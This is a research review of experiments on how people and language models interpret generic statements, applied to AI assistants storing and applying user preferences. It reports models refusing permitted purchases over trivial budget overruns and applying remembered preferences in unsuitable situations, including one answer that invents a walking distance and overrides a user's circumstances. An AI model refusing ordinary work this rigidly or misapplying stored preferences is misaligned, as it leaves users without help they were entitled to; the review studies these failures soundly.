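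Young children show the same pattern. In *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics*, Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) showed people pictures of six invented animals, of which none, two, four or all had a feature such as spots. Four- and five-year-olds accepted generics at a wide range of prevalence, but assumed that a new generic held for nearly every animal. Children aged 7 to 11 still didn't interpret "most" as adults do. This fits Leslie's view that generics come more naturally than quantifiers.

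### How large the gap is

Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, argue that generics are not special in this respect. The 2010 experiment found no gap for "most". People inferred 78% from it, and the average prevalence at which they accepted it was 76.9%. But the average of the levels someone accepts can be higher than the lowest level they would accept. A person who thinks "most" means "more than half" will accept it at 70% and 90%, which average 80%. Similarly, a person who accepts a generic at 50%, 70% and 90% has an average of 70%, so the figure of 69.1% may overstate how much people require.

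Reuter and colleagues asked one group for the minimum percentage that would make each sentence true, and another group for the percentage they would infer from it. In the first study, 114 participants judged plain features such as red feathers. The two groups' answers differed by about ten percentage points for sentences with "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". The difference for generics went in the same direction but was not statistically significant. In the second study, 104 participants judged features such as "deadly red feathers", and the difference was significant for all these sentence types, including generics.

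Their method also has a weakness, because asking people for a minimum encourages them to work out a rule. Someone might say that at least 80% of lorches must have purple feathers for "Lorches have purple feathers" to be true, yet call the sentence true when told that half do. Users don't work out a minimum before describing their tastes, so the original true-or-false task is probably closer to what happens when they type "I prefer cheaper options".

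In both studies, people gave much lower percentages for "usually" than for the bare generic, both when setting a minimum and when drawing an inference. So a human reader would probably take "usually prefers cheaper options" to describe a weaker pattern than "prefers cheaper options". If a user's record supports only the weaker claim, the assistant's notes should include "usually".

People may also be reluctant to use generics when only a small minority of a group has a feature. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) showed 175 psychology students how many members of two groups of aliens had some feature. The students rated how justifiable a generic about one of the groups was, from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.40 when about 75% of the group had the feature, −0.16 at 50% and −1.31 at 25%. "Justifiable" may be a stricter standard than "true", and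 each student saw all three levels, which may have lowered the ratings for the smaller percentages. Even so, most of these students would presumably not have used a generic when only a quarter of the group had the feature.

The same experiment tested whether people judge a generic by comparing the group with another one. Prevalence in the group itself explained 66% of the variation in ratings, whereas the difference formula that Kochari and colleagues proposed explained less than 1%. The design favoured prevalence, because the two groups never differed by more than about 20 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that someone who says she prefers cheaper options probably wants them in at least half of the choices she has in mind, not just more often than her friends do.

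Sentences other than generics can also lead people to generalize widely. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought* (Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues) describes a 2021 study by Hoicka and colleagues about an invented group of people called Zarpies. Children and adults who heard "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" expected a new Zarpie to do so, and "most Zarpies sleep in tall trees" had much the same effect.

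Reuter and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is that people typically use such sentences when prevalence is high, so listeners come to expect it. That makes sense for animal colours. When Tessler and Goodman asked people how common various properties were in different species, they mostly rated redness close to zero, but rated it at 50% or 100% for some species. Someone who hears that lorches have purple feathers can rule out zero and reasonably guess that nearly all of them do. How often people choose cheaper hotels probably varies more evenly, with many people choosing them some of the time, so an assistant shouldn't assume that a stated preference about price holds 95% of the time.

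Repetition could make the problem worse. Reuter and colleagues describe how an asymmetry could widen the gap between belief and fact as people pass generics on. An assistant that repeatedly rewrites its summary of a user could do the same on its own. It might turn "chose the cheaper hotel on four of six trips" into "prefers cheaper hotels", and at the next update turn that into "almost always wants the cheapest hotel".

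### Accepting "all" when it is false

People sometimes treat a sentence with "all" as if it were a generic, which psychologists call overgeneralization. In *Do ducks lay eggs?*, Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues asked 28 Princeton undergraduates whether each of a set of sentences about familiar kinds was true, then had them estimate how many members of the kind had the property it described. The sentences covered properties that are characteristic of a kind, properties that most members merely happen to have, and striking properties.

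| Property | Example | Accepted the generic | Estimated prevalence after the generic | Accepted the "all" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | Ducks lay eggs | 89% | 70% | 46% |
| Majority | Cars have radios | 68% | 80% | 7% |
| Striking | Ticks carry Lyme disease | 68% | 36% | 7% |

Participants accepted a false "all" sentence in nearly half of their answers when the property was characteristic. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that people process "all ducks lay eggs" as "ducks lay eggs" because it takes less effort. Alternatively, people may leave male ducks out of the count. In Tessler and Goodman's survey, some participants said that 100% of several kinds of birds lay eggs, perhaps because they were thinking only of females. The Princeton study was small and exploratory, and its results don't show which explanation is right.

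The difference matters little when a user writes "I always take the cheapest flight". Whether she is speaking loosely or means every flight of the kind she has in mind, she may not have meant to include the flight to a funeral. But the 7% figures show that people don't apply "all" to just any majority. These experiments also tested descriptions, not orders, so they don't justify treating "never book a layover" as a loose remark.

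Reminding people of exceptions lowers their acceptance of generics much less than their acceptance of "all" sentences. In an earlier experiment that Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues describe, people judged sentences such as "tigers have stripes" after reading a short passage. When the passage mentioned exceptions such as albino tigers, acceptance of the generics fell from 99% to 87%, while acceptance of the "all" versions fell from 81% to 48%. If the assistant reminds a user about the funeral, she will probably still say that she prefers cheaper options, though she may take back "always". So even if she still endorses the general statement, the assistant can't conclude from this that it applies to the funeral.

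People may also keep applying a generic to new cases after meeting an exception. In another experiment that Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues report, children heard that "pagons are friendly" and then met an unfriendly one. They still expected a new pagon to be friendly 65% of the time, compared with 27% when the original sentence was about "these pagons". An assistant that shortens "I want cheap hotels for these two trips" to "wants cheap hotels" drops the word "these", which would have kept a human listener from generalizing.

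### Alarming properties and bad experiences

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman also tested Leslie's proposal that people accept generics more readily when the property is striking. In one version of their materials, the morseths' silver fur shed particles that lodged in people's lungs and made it impossible to breathe. People accepted generics about such features 68% of the time, compared with 55% for plain features and 48% for features that other animals shared. The effect was strongest when only 10% or 30% of the animals had the feature. It disappeared when the sentence began with "most".

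But the dangerous fur was also unique to morseths, so the experiment couldn't show whether danger or distinctiveness made the difference. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* separated the two. Participants saw pictures of 25 animals from each of two islands, and the share with the feature ranged from 12% to 92%. Danger did make generics more acceptable, but the paper concludes that earlier work may have overestimated the effect. In a separate survey in the same paper, people accepted some of the linguists' standard examples less often than researchers have assumed.

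Other recent studies found similar or weaker effects of danger. Hermans and colleagues found that danger mattered only when about half the group had the feature, and even then it raised the average rating only from −0.23 to −0.09. Reuter and colleagues found no sign that people accept a generic statement about a dangerous feature when a smaller share of the group has it. Danger seems to have only a small effect on whether people accept a generic statement, and perhaps matters most when they are undecided about whether enough of the group has the feature.

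Danger appears to have the opposite effect on listeners. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues told adults and children aged four and five about invented creatures called glippets, which loved to play either with toys or with fire, and asked whether a new glippet would do the same. Both age groups expected this less often for fire than for toys. In a second experiment, participants also met one or three glippets that were exceptions. More exceptions made adults less willing to extend either kind of property to a new glippet. Children responded to the number of exceptions only when the property was striking, and their answers in that condition were no better than chance.

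Cella and colleagues point out that playing with fire is dangerous mainly for the glippet itself, and that people may expect any creature to enjoy toys more than fire. In their own studies, which avoided this comparison, participants still inferred a lower prevalence from generics about dangerous properties than from generics about neutral ones. The uncertain-threshold model predicts this result because people already think dangerous properties are rare. Van Rooij and Schulz's theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that alarming features seem more typical and therefore more common.

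The closest parallel among preference statements may be a complaint after one bad experience. Suppose a user writes "I hate hotels near stations" after a sleepless night beside the tracks. Her remark suggests both a belief that such hotels are generally noisy and a dislike of staying in them. One noisy room is weak evidence for the belief, and the experiments suggest that listeners would allow for some exaggeration. But her wish to avoid another such night may apply to every trip she takes, even if few station hotels are noisy.

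An assistant that dismissed her complaint as an overreaction and booked another room beside the tracks would be confusing these two numbers. Her objection seems to have been to the noise, so the assistant could reasonably suggest a station hotel with soundproofed rooms and tell her why. If she had instead been robbed outside the hotel, soundproofing would be no reason to suggest another station hotel.

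### From groups to one person

A general preference statement covers many choices by one person, whereas a generic about lorches covers many animals, so Tessler and Goodman's experiments on habituals are closer to the assistant's problem. They first asked 40 people how many men and women had ever done each of 31 things, such as smoking cigarettes or writing novels, and how often a typical person who had done it did so. In the next experiment, 150 people read statements such as "In the past month, Bill smoked cigarettes 3 times" and said whether they agreed that "Bill smokes cigarettes".

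Each person described had done an activity three times, but the activity and the period varied. About 81% agreed that someone who had gone to the movies three times in a year "goes to the movies". Only 45% agreed that someone who had played the banjo three times in two years "plays the banjo". Across 93 combinations of activity and period, frequency alone explained about a third of the variation in agreement. Frequency and how unusual the activity was together explained 58%, and the uncertain-threshold model explained 89%.

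Distinctive behaviour isn't always enough to support a generalization about someone. Hardly anyone plays the banjo, so three sessions in two years set a person apart, but people who play it tend to play often, so three sessions seem too few to say that the person plays the banjo. An assistant that infers preferences from behaviour could likewise read too much into one hostel stay. The stay might distinguish a business traveller from all her colleagues and still be a poor reason to offer her hostels from then on.

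In their third experiment, Tessler and Goodman tested whether a habitual describes what someone has done or what they are likely to do. They gave 150 people the same sort of information about 21 of the activities, sometimes adding a sentence about the previous day. Another 120 people predicted how often the person would do the activity in future. Without the added sentence, agreement with the habitual averaged 85%. It rose to 90% when the sentence made the activity more likely (for example, John had just bought a pack of cigarettes) and fell to 29% when it made the activity less likely (for example, John had quit smoking).

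Past frequency couldn't explain the fall, because it was the same in all three conditions. The model based on expected future frequency fitted very well, but without beliefs about how common each activity is, predictions about the future explained only 52% of the variation.

One piece of news can therefore outweigh a long record. If a user who has booked cheap rooms for years writes that she has paid off her loan and wants to travel in comfort, an assistant should expect her choices to change, even before she makes another booking. But 29% agreement is well above zero, perhaps because some participants doubted that John would stay off cigarettes. The assistant might likewise keep considering price until the user's next few bookings confirm the change.

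*The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* reports that Bian and Cimpian (2021) also tested habituals, which are sentences about what an individual generally does. When the behaviour was infrequent, people accepted habituals more readily if it was striking or dangerous, just as they did generics about kinds. The effects were smaller than in 2010, and too small to explain why people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". According to Hermans and colleagues, danger had an effect size of 0.035 in one of the studies, meaning it accounted for about 3.5% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Other studies reviewed in the same paper found that people are sometimes less willing to generalize about a person from negative behaviour. One furious message about a delayed flight is thus weak evidence that the user generally cares more about punctuality than price.

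The tense of a sentence may also affect how widely people apply it. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople and experts thought that generic scientific conclusions applied more widely than conclusions in the past tense, although they found the past tense more credible. Earlier work with only laypeople found no such difference in scope. If the newer result extends to notes about a person, "chose the cheaper hotel in March" would invite less generalization than "prefers cheaper hotels", and would be easier to defend if the user asks what the note is based on.

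None of the experiments on habitual statements tested what a listener infers. Participants judged whether "Bill smokes cigarettes" was true, but they did not estimate from that sentence alone how often he smoked. They also did not describe their own tastes. People who describe their own tastes know their reasons, which an observer can only guess at, but they may also want to seem thriftier than they are. A direct test would ask people to state their preferences, track their choices for several months, and measure how well listeners could predict those choices from the statements. Until researchers run such a test, the size of any asymmetry for preferences is a guess.

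### Choosing a menu

da Silva Neves and Kaci did study people's own preferences, in the menu experiment that favoured the optimistic and pessimistic readings of "I prefer A to B". They asked 30 first-year psychology students in Toulouse to imagine composing a meal in a restaurant. Each menu had fish or meat, white or red wine, and ice cream or cake, which makes eight menus. The students ranked these, then compared 31 pairs. Three pairs were of single items, such as white wine and red, and the other 28 covered every possible pair of menus.

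Da Silva Neves and Kaci turned each student's answers into three to seven short preference statements, such as "white over red" or "with red wine, meat over fish". They then used each of the four readings to build a ranking of menus from the statements, and compared it with the student's own. Distances in the table are in ranks, so lower is better.

| Measure | Ceteris paribus | Strong | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
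|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students whose statements came out inconsistent | 36.6% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean distance for the student's favourite menu | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mean distance over all the menus the student ranked | 2.44 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 2.53 |

The first two rows favour the optimistic and pessimistic readings, and da Silva Neves and Kaci conclude that these are psychologically more plausible. The third row doesn't support that conclusion, because over the whole ranking the ceteris paribus and strong readings came slightly closer to the students' answers. The strong reading's advantage over the pessimistic one was statistically significant.

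The first row is also puzzling because it shows ceteris paribus as inconsistent more often than the strong reading. Ceteris paribus makes only some of the comparisons that the strong reading makes, so any ranking that satisfies the strong reading also satisfies ceteris paribus. It should therefore never be inconsistent more often. Either the reported rates contain an error or they measure something other than consistency as the paper defines it.

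The second row may partly reflect how the optimistic algorithm works. The algorithm ranks every menu as high as the statements allow, so several menus often share a rank. A favourite that ties for first place has a distance of zero, so even a useless ranking that put all eight menus first would get a perfect score.

The study was also narrow. The meals were imaginary, only 30 students took part, and the researchers wrote the preference statements. Nobody had to interpret a sentence that somebody else had said. Preferences about wine also depend on the dish, so they are a poor guide to preferences about price.

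The experiment therefore gives an assistant little reason to stop reading "I prefer cheaper options" as a preference for cheaper options, other things being equal. It is better evidence that the right reading depends on what the preference is about. If a user says she prefers white wine to red and then orders a steak, the assistant should check what she likes with steak before choosing a bottle.

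## How language models handle generic sentences and exceptions

A language model that interpreted generics as defaults could follow "prefers cheaper options" for most purchases but set it aside for a funeral, which it could not do if it interpreted the phrase as "always wants the cheapest option." Researchers have tested models for both readings, but mostly with sentences about kinds of things, such as birds, rather than about users.

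### Defaults or universal rules

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning taken from benchmark problems in logic. Each question gave premises and asked whether a conclusion followed "defeasibly", meaning that it is reasonable but may later be withdrawn. In the main condition, the models could answer only yes or no. Four of the patterns have close counterparts among preferences.

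| Premises | What follows | With preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies. | She prefers cheaper options, so she wants the cheaper cable. |
| Birds fly. Penguins are birds that don't fly. Tweety is a penguin. | Tweety doesn't fly. | She prefers window seats, but the aisle at night, so she wants the aisle tonight. |
| Quakers are pacifists. Republicans are not. Nixon is both. | Nothing about whether Nixon is a pacifist. | She prefers cheap flights and direct flights, and the direct flight costs more. |
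| Heavy blocks are normally on the table. A and B are both heavy, but A is somewhere else. | B is on the table. | She paid more to reach a funeral on time, but she still wants a cheap flight for her holiday. |

On the 15 patterns with uncontroversial answers, the best models scored far above the 50% expected from guessing: Claude 3 Opus got 96.5% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and an early version of GPT-4 93.5%. Seven models scored close to chance, and one version of Code Llama got only 6.5% right. The models gave much the same answers when the questions were about made-up creatures called zarpies, so their answers seem to depend on the form of the argument and not just on facts about dogs and birds.

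Models did worse on the fourth pattern, in which the premises also mention an irrelevant exception. Averaged over all 28 models, accuracy was 59.2% on these questions, compared with 80.5% on questions that simply applied a default. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did not conclude that a hummingbird called Henry drinks nectar, because another hummingbird called Frank doesn't. An assistant that reasoned like this might stop looking for cheap hotels after its user had paid for one expensive flight.

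High scores on these questions also don't show that a model knows what kind of rule a generic is. Kirkpatrick and Sterken therefore asked some of the questions in two other ways. One version asked whether the conclusion followed deductively (with certainty), which it never does from a generic. The other asked the same thing but put "all" in front of the generic, so that the conclusion did follow. The table gives the average share of yes answers for four of the patterns. The last three are new here. One infers that Mary isn't an adult because adults have driving licences and she has none. The other two add an irrelevant fact or an irrelevant rule to the Tweety example.

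| Pattern | Generic, "defeasibly" | Generic, "deductively" | "All", "deductively" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird, so he flies | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| Mary has no licence, so she isn't an adult | 80% | 66% | 69% |
| Tweety, with an irrelevant fact | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Tweety, with an irrelevant rule | 73% | 70% | 65% |
| Correct answer | Yes | No | Yes |

The models answered yes almost as often when given "dogs have tails" as when given "all dogs have tails", even when the question asked whether the conclusion was certain. They may have treated the generic as a universal rule, ignored the word "deductively", or tended to answer yes regardless of the question. The averages include some weak models, but stronger models were not clearly better at this. On the simplest pattern, models that were better at applying defaults tended to be worse at denying that the conclusion was certain (correlation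 −0.68).

Asking the models to reason step by step often made them less accurate. Among those that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found four common errors. The models treated generics as universal rules, required certainty where a reasonable guess would do, relied too heavily on frequencies, or reasoned sensibly and then gave an answer that didn't match their reasoning. None of the 28 models is newer than 2024. Developers usually train current models to reason at length, so prompting them to do so may now have a different effect.

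The questions are also easier than the assistant's problem because the premises name every exception. A model that reads "penguins don't fly" only has to combine that with "birds fly". Nobody tells an assistant that funerals are an exception to "I prefer cheaper options", so it has to notice this itself. A model that answers every question correctly could still miss this exception and book a cheaper flight that arrives after the funeral.

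### Exceptions that unsettle the rule

Earlier studies had found that exceptions could have too much influence. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) asked seven medium-sized open models whether a generic such as "Birds fly" was true. When a model answered yes, they added an exception, such as "Penguins don't fly", and asked again. Every model agreed significantly less often the second time. With abstract sentences such as "Birds have property P", agreement fell to zero for four of the models.

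Leidinger and colleagues conclude that this matches human reasoning, but their own account of it suggests otherwise. People know about penguins and still say that birds fly. In the experiment that reminded people of albino tigers, 87% still accepted that tigers have stripes. A model that gives up a generic because of one exception is treating it as a universal rule.

But the exception may not have caused the models to change their answers. Agreement also fell when the added sentence supported the generic, as "Owls fly" does, and in one model it fell below 10% on the abstract sentences. Irrelevant sentences about garden hoes or lions could have a similar effect, and on everyday generics, irrelevant sentences brought agreement below 50% in four of the seven models. Perhaps the models treated the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. An assistant with this weakness might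 drop a user's preference just because she asked "Are you sure?"

Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, told models that sheep have horns and that a Yeb is a sheep, then asked whether it logically followed that a Yeb has horns. GPT-3.5 answered yes to 89% of such questions and GPT-4 to 99%. When they added that sheep whose horns people had removed for safety have no horns, those rates fell to 12% and 73%, although the added statement gave no information about the Yeb.

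Strictly, the correct answer is no in both cases, since "sheep have horns" doesn't guarantee that any particular sheep has them. GPT-3.5 therefore gave more correct answers after reading about the hornless sheep, but for a bad reason. More charitably, Allaway and colleagues suggest that people usually mention things because they are relevant, so the remark might imply that the Yeb has lost its horns. Users also mention things because they are relevant. If a woman booking a trip mentions that she once paid extra to avoid a terrible hostel, she may well be asking for something better this time.

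The same study tested whether models overgeneralize as people do when they accept "all ducks lay eggs". The models had to suggest the five best quantifiers to fill a blank in front of each generic. Depending on the model, the five included "all" or "every" for under 10% to over 90% of the generics. This measure can overstate overgeneralization, because a model can list "all" as one of five options even if it would judge the universal statement false. Adding an exception made GPT-4 less likely to suggest these words but made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more likely to. GPT-4 was better at finding narrower wording, such as "only female", which keeps the generalization and allows for the exception.

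### How much models think a generic claims

If models and people tend to turn generics into "all", storing each preference with a quantifier such as "usually" or "sometimes" could help, though there may be no standard quantifier for generics. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, collected 970 generics that people had written online and checked whether "all", "most" or "some" made the rest of each sentence easiest for a language model to predict. "All" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of the generics, and "some" was the best fit for nearly 20%.

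The method is rough. For example, it assigned "some" to "Ocean currents carry water over long distances", which seems to be true of ocean currents in general. But in the same experiments, generics depended more on context than sentences with quantifiers did. If that also holds for preferences, removing the surrounding conversation does more harm to "prefers cheaper hotels" than to "chose the cheaper hotel on most trips".

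Newer models judge generics in a fairly human way, at least for familiar kinds. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash, how acceptable they found several hundred generics. The models' judgments depended on both how common a property is and how well it distinguishes the kind, and they favoured properties that are characteristic of the kind. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are. Unlike the people in some experiments, the models were no more likely to accept a generic when the property was striking.

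The models' ratings depended most on whether they judged the sentence to be factually true. Abassy and colleagues also found a direction corresponding to factual truth in the internal activity of each of six small models. Pushing the activity along this direction raised the model's ratings more than pushing it along the direction for any other factor studied, except for a tie in one model.

Knowing that a preference statement is true is much less useful for deciding when to apply it. "I prefer cheaper options" stays true even when the user is flying to a funeral, so a model that applies the preference whenever the statement is true may apply it when it shouldn't.

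These experiments mostly test whether models accept a generic. *Generics in science communication* comes closer to testing what models infer from one. It asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how widely scientific conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" apply, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. For conclusions in generic form, ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 higher. Psychologists and biomedical researchers gave lower ratings than laypeople.

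Both models interpreted generics more broadly than human readers did, and human readers probably already interpret them too broadly. The differences are modest, however, and the models' training data may have included some of the findings. A model trained on statin research has reason to apply a conclusion about statins widely, but it has no such information about a stranger's taste in hotels.

The study also casts doubt on writing notes in the past tense to discourage generalization. The past tense narrowed the two models' ratings less than it narrowed laypeople's, so it may not be enough for a note that a model will read.

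### Exceptions to a limit

A user can also give an assistant an explicit limit, and models have applied such limits too rigidly. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) includes a scenario in which a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to spend more than $10, but the shop charges $10.01. Of the people given this choice, 92.3% bought the flour, while the models almost always refused. GPT-4o's stated reason was that keeping to the budget "respects your friend's wishes and maintains trust".

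The study compared 303 people with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used six scenarios, each with ten versions that broke a rule by different amounts. People became stricter as the violation grew. Most would deliver a package 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, but 90.6% refused to deliver it 15 miles outside. The models often refused at every level of violation. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 comparisons. Google's models were the most flexible, but they still refused significantly more often than people in 48 of the 60.

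Telling the models to apply an ethical theory made little difference, and asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly. Training them further on people's yes-or-no decisions worked much better, especially when the examples included people's explanations. Just 50 such explanations brought OpenAI's models closer to human decisions, even in scenarios unrelated to their training examples. This makes sense because a model could learn to ignore budgets from "yes, buy the flour", whereas from "a cent won't matter to her, and she needs the cake" it can learn what to look for in other cases.

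Human decisions are not always the right target, though. In the welfare scenario, 79.1% of participants approved benefits for a family whose income was one dollar over the threshold, which an official may have no authority to do. In the flour scenario, participants were guessing what the friend would want. The scenarios also required a decision on the spot, whereas a real assistant could message the friend, and GPT-4o's advice to tell her about the price would then be reasonable.

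The results also don't carry over directly to general preferences. A $10 limit is exact, so paying $10.01 for the flour breaks it, and the only question is whether the friend would mind. "I prefer cheaper flour" sets no limit, so an assistant that buys a better brand for a dollar more may have misjudged how much the speaker cares about price, but it hasn't disobeyed her. A model might therefore be far too strict about limits and still weigh preferences sensibly, or the reverse. Training a model to be more flexible about one could also make it too casual about the other, so developers would need to test both.

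### When a remark becomes a stored generic

An assistant can lose the difference between a limit and a preference when it summarizes what its user said. Suppose a user writes, "I'm between jobs, so keep hotels under $100 for these two trips." The assistant might save this as "prefers budget hotels", which leaves out the reason, the amount and the restriction to two trips. Or it might save "hotel limit: $100", which keeps the amount but turns a temporary budget into a permanent rule. Six months later, when she has a good job, the first note could lead the assistant to suggest hostels, and the second could lead it to reject a $101 room that she would love.

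Several studies give reason to expect such mistakes, although none tested notes about users. In *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026) scored essays from 0 to 1 by how many of their clauses made generic statements. Scores clustered around 0.5 to 0.6 for essays by both schoolchildren and adults, and around 0.7 to 0.8 for essays by language models, including recent ones such as ChatGPT-5.2.

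But this is only weak evidence about memory. The score depends mainly on whether a clause is about a whole kind of thing, so "community service builds skills" counts as generic, while "Anna prefers budget hotels" would add little to the score because it is about one person. Fomsgaard and colleagues show that models write about the world in general terms when they argue a case, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they overgeneralize about individuals.

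Summaries of research are a closer comparison, because a model has to shorten someone else's text without changing its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 that many widely used models overgeneralized scientific conclusions when summarizing them, and newer models tended to do so more than older ones. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse*, asking the chatbots to be accurate made the problem worse. Telling an assistant to keep accurate notes may therefore not help.

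Models may even choose general wording over more cautious wording. *Generics in science communication* asked people and models how best to report a result from a single study. 6% of people chose a bare generic, such as "XYZ is an effective treatment", but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time, often because it sounded confident and direct. DeepSeek, like most people, usually chose "this study suggests". This tendency varies between models, so developers can presumably change it.

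A better memory note for the woman between jobs would be something like "Asked for hotels under $100 for two trips in March, while between jobs; not a lasting preference." Short, confident notes such as "prefers budget hotels" are attractive for memory too, because they save space and are easy to read. The better note is about five times as long, but it gives a later model the context to infer that the budget no longer applies.

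## How often assistants apply preferences in the wrong situation

Early tests of remembered preferences checked only whether a model followed them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user reveals a preference and later asks a question that makes the preference easy to forget. For example, a user who has said she dislikes jazz later asks what to do on a trip to New Orleans, where an ordinary list of attractions would include plenty of jazz. PrefEval has 1,000 such pairs of preference and question, each in three forms, and in all of them an answer that ignored the preference would conflict with it.

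PrefEval tests whether an assistant remembers and follows its user's preferences. This was a reasonable place to start, since an assistant that forgets them is not much use. But a model could do well on PrefEval by applying every preference to every request. If a user who dislikes jazz were planning a New Orleans trip for her father, who loves it, that model would leave out the jazz clubs he wanted to visit, and PrefEval would not reveal the problem. Newer benchmarks include cases like this, so a model has to set some preferences aside to score well.

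### The same request in two situations

PairPref is the most direct of these tests. Lu and colleagues built it from 1,227 pairs of situations. Each pair keeps the same preference and request but changes the circumstances, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two situations. In one pair, a user who finds any food that isn't mouth-numbingly hot "not worth ordering" is at a noodle restaurant and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, she is choosing her own dinner. In the second, she is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce, and the model has to infer that it should suggest something mild.

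GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, using 45 preferences about things like food, films and routines. In about a quarter of the pairs, the change is in who will benefit from the choice. A second model checked that each pair made sense, and a third helped remove pairs in which the preferred reply looked best even without knowledge of the user or the situation.

Lu and colleagues gave eight models two tasks. In the first, the model chose from four replies: one that followed the preference, one that departed from it and said so, one that departed from it without comment, and one that was off topic. In the second, the model wrote its own answers. It succeeded on a pair of situations only if it used the preference in the first, didn't use it at all in the second, and gave a suitable answer in both. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the written answers.

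| Model | Chose correctly in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
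| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Seven of the eight models chose correctly in more than half of the pairs, but all eight wrote suitable answers in fewer than a fifth. The written answers usually failed because they used the preference in both situations. Claude Opus 5 was the best at choosing, yet its written answers relied on the preference only 1.5 points less in the second situation than in the first, on a 100-point scale. Even when a model had chosen both replies in a pair correctly, it used the preference in both of its own answers 72% to 92% of the time.

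One of Opus 5's failures shows how this happens. The user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and rules out instant and chain coffee. She is at a market hall counter with a free afternoon and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, her payment wristband has enough credit for anything the counter makes. In the second, it has enough only for the self-serve urn.

Opus 5 chose well from the four replies, picking an Ethiopian pour-over in the first situation and the house drip coffee in the second. In its own answer to the first situation, it sensibly suggested asking the staff which single-origin coffee they had ready for pour-over and how they brewed it, and perhaps adding a regional pastry.

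Opus 5 began its answer to the second situation with "Skip the urn." It told the user that this coffee would be nothing like what she usually drinks and that buying it would be "a poor trade". It advised her to spend her credit on food made in the hall and then walk to a café that pours coffee to order, because "three kilometres is only 35–40 minutes on foot". No distance appears in the request or the situation, so the three kilometres may have come from one of the other memories in the model's input.

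The judge decided that both answers had used the preference but that the second didn't suit the situation. That verdict is reasonable, since a pastry may well cost more than the one drink she could afford. But the model had ruled out the urn because of her preference, and then planned the rest of her afternoon around finding better coffee.

### Jokes in a loan application

An assistant can also misapply a preference when it writes for someone else to read. In BenchPreS, Yoon and colleagues had ten models write messages for 39 formal tasks, such as applying for a bank loan, asking a court clerk for an accommodation at a hearing, or explaining a rental history to a tenant-screening company. The models wrote on behalf of ten invented users, each with about 152 remembered attributes. Five of these were preferences about the assistant's writing: the role it should play, the format, the tone, markers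 such as emojis or bold text, and a nickname.

Human annotators decided which preferences suited each task. On average 1.7 of the five did and 3.3 did not. For example, bold text might be fine in a message to a tax agent, but a humorous tone would not be. Yoon and colleagues then measured what share of the unsuitable preferences each model applied anyway, and what share of the suitable ones it applied. Six of the ten models scored as follows:

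| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones, and Qwen3 applied unsuitable ones slightly more often than suitable ones. One loan application in the study opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" A rental history written from a comedian's perspective included a joke that it was as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention. Poor recall doesn't explain the results, because all ten models could list every stored preference when asked.

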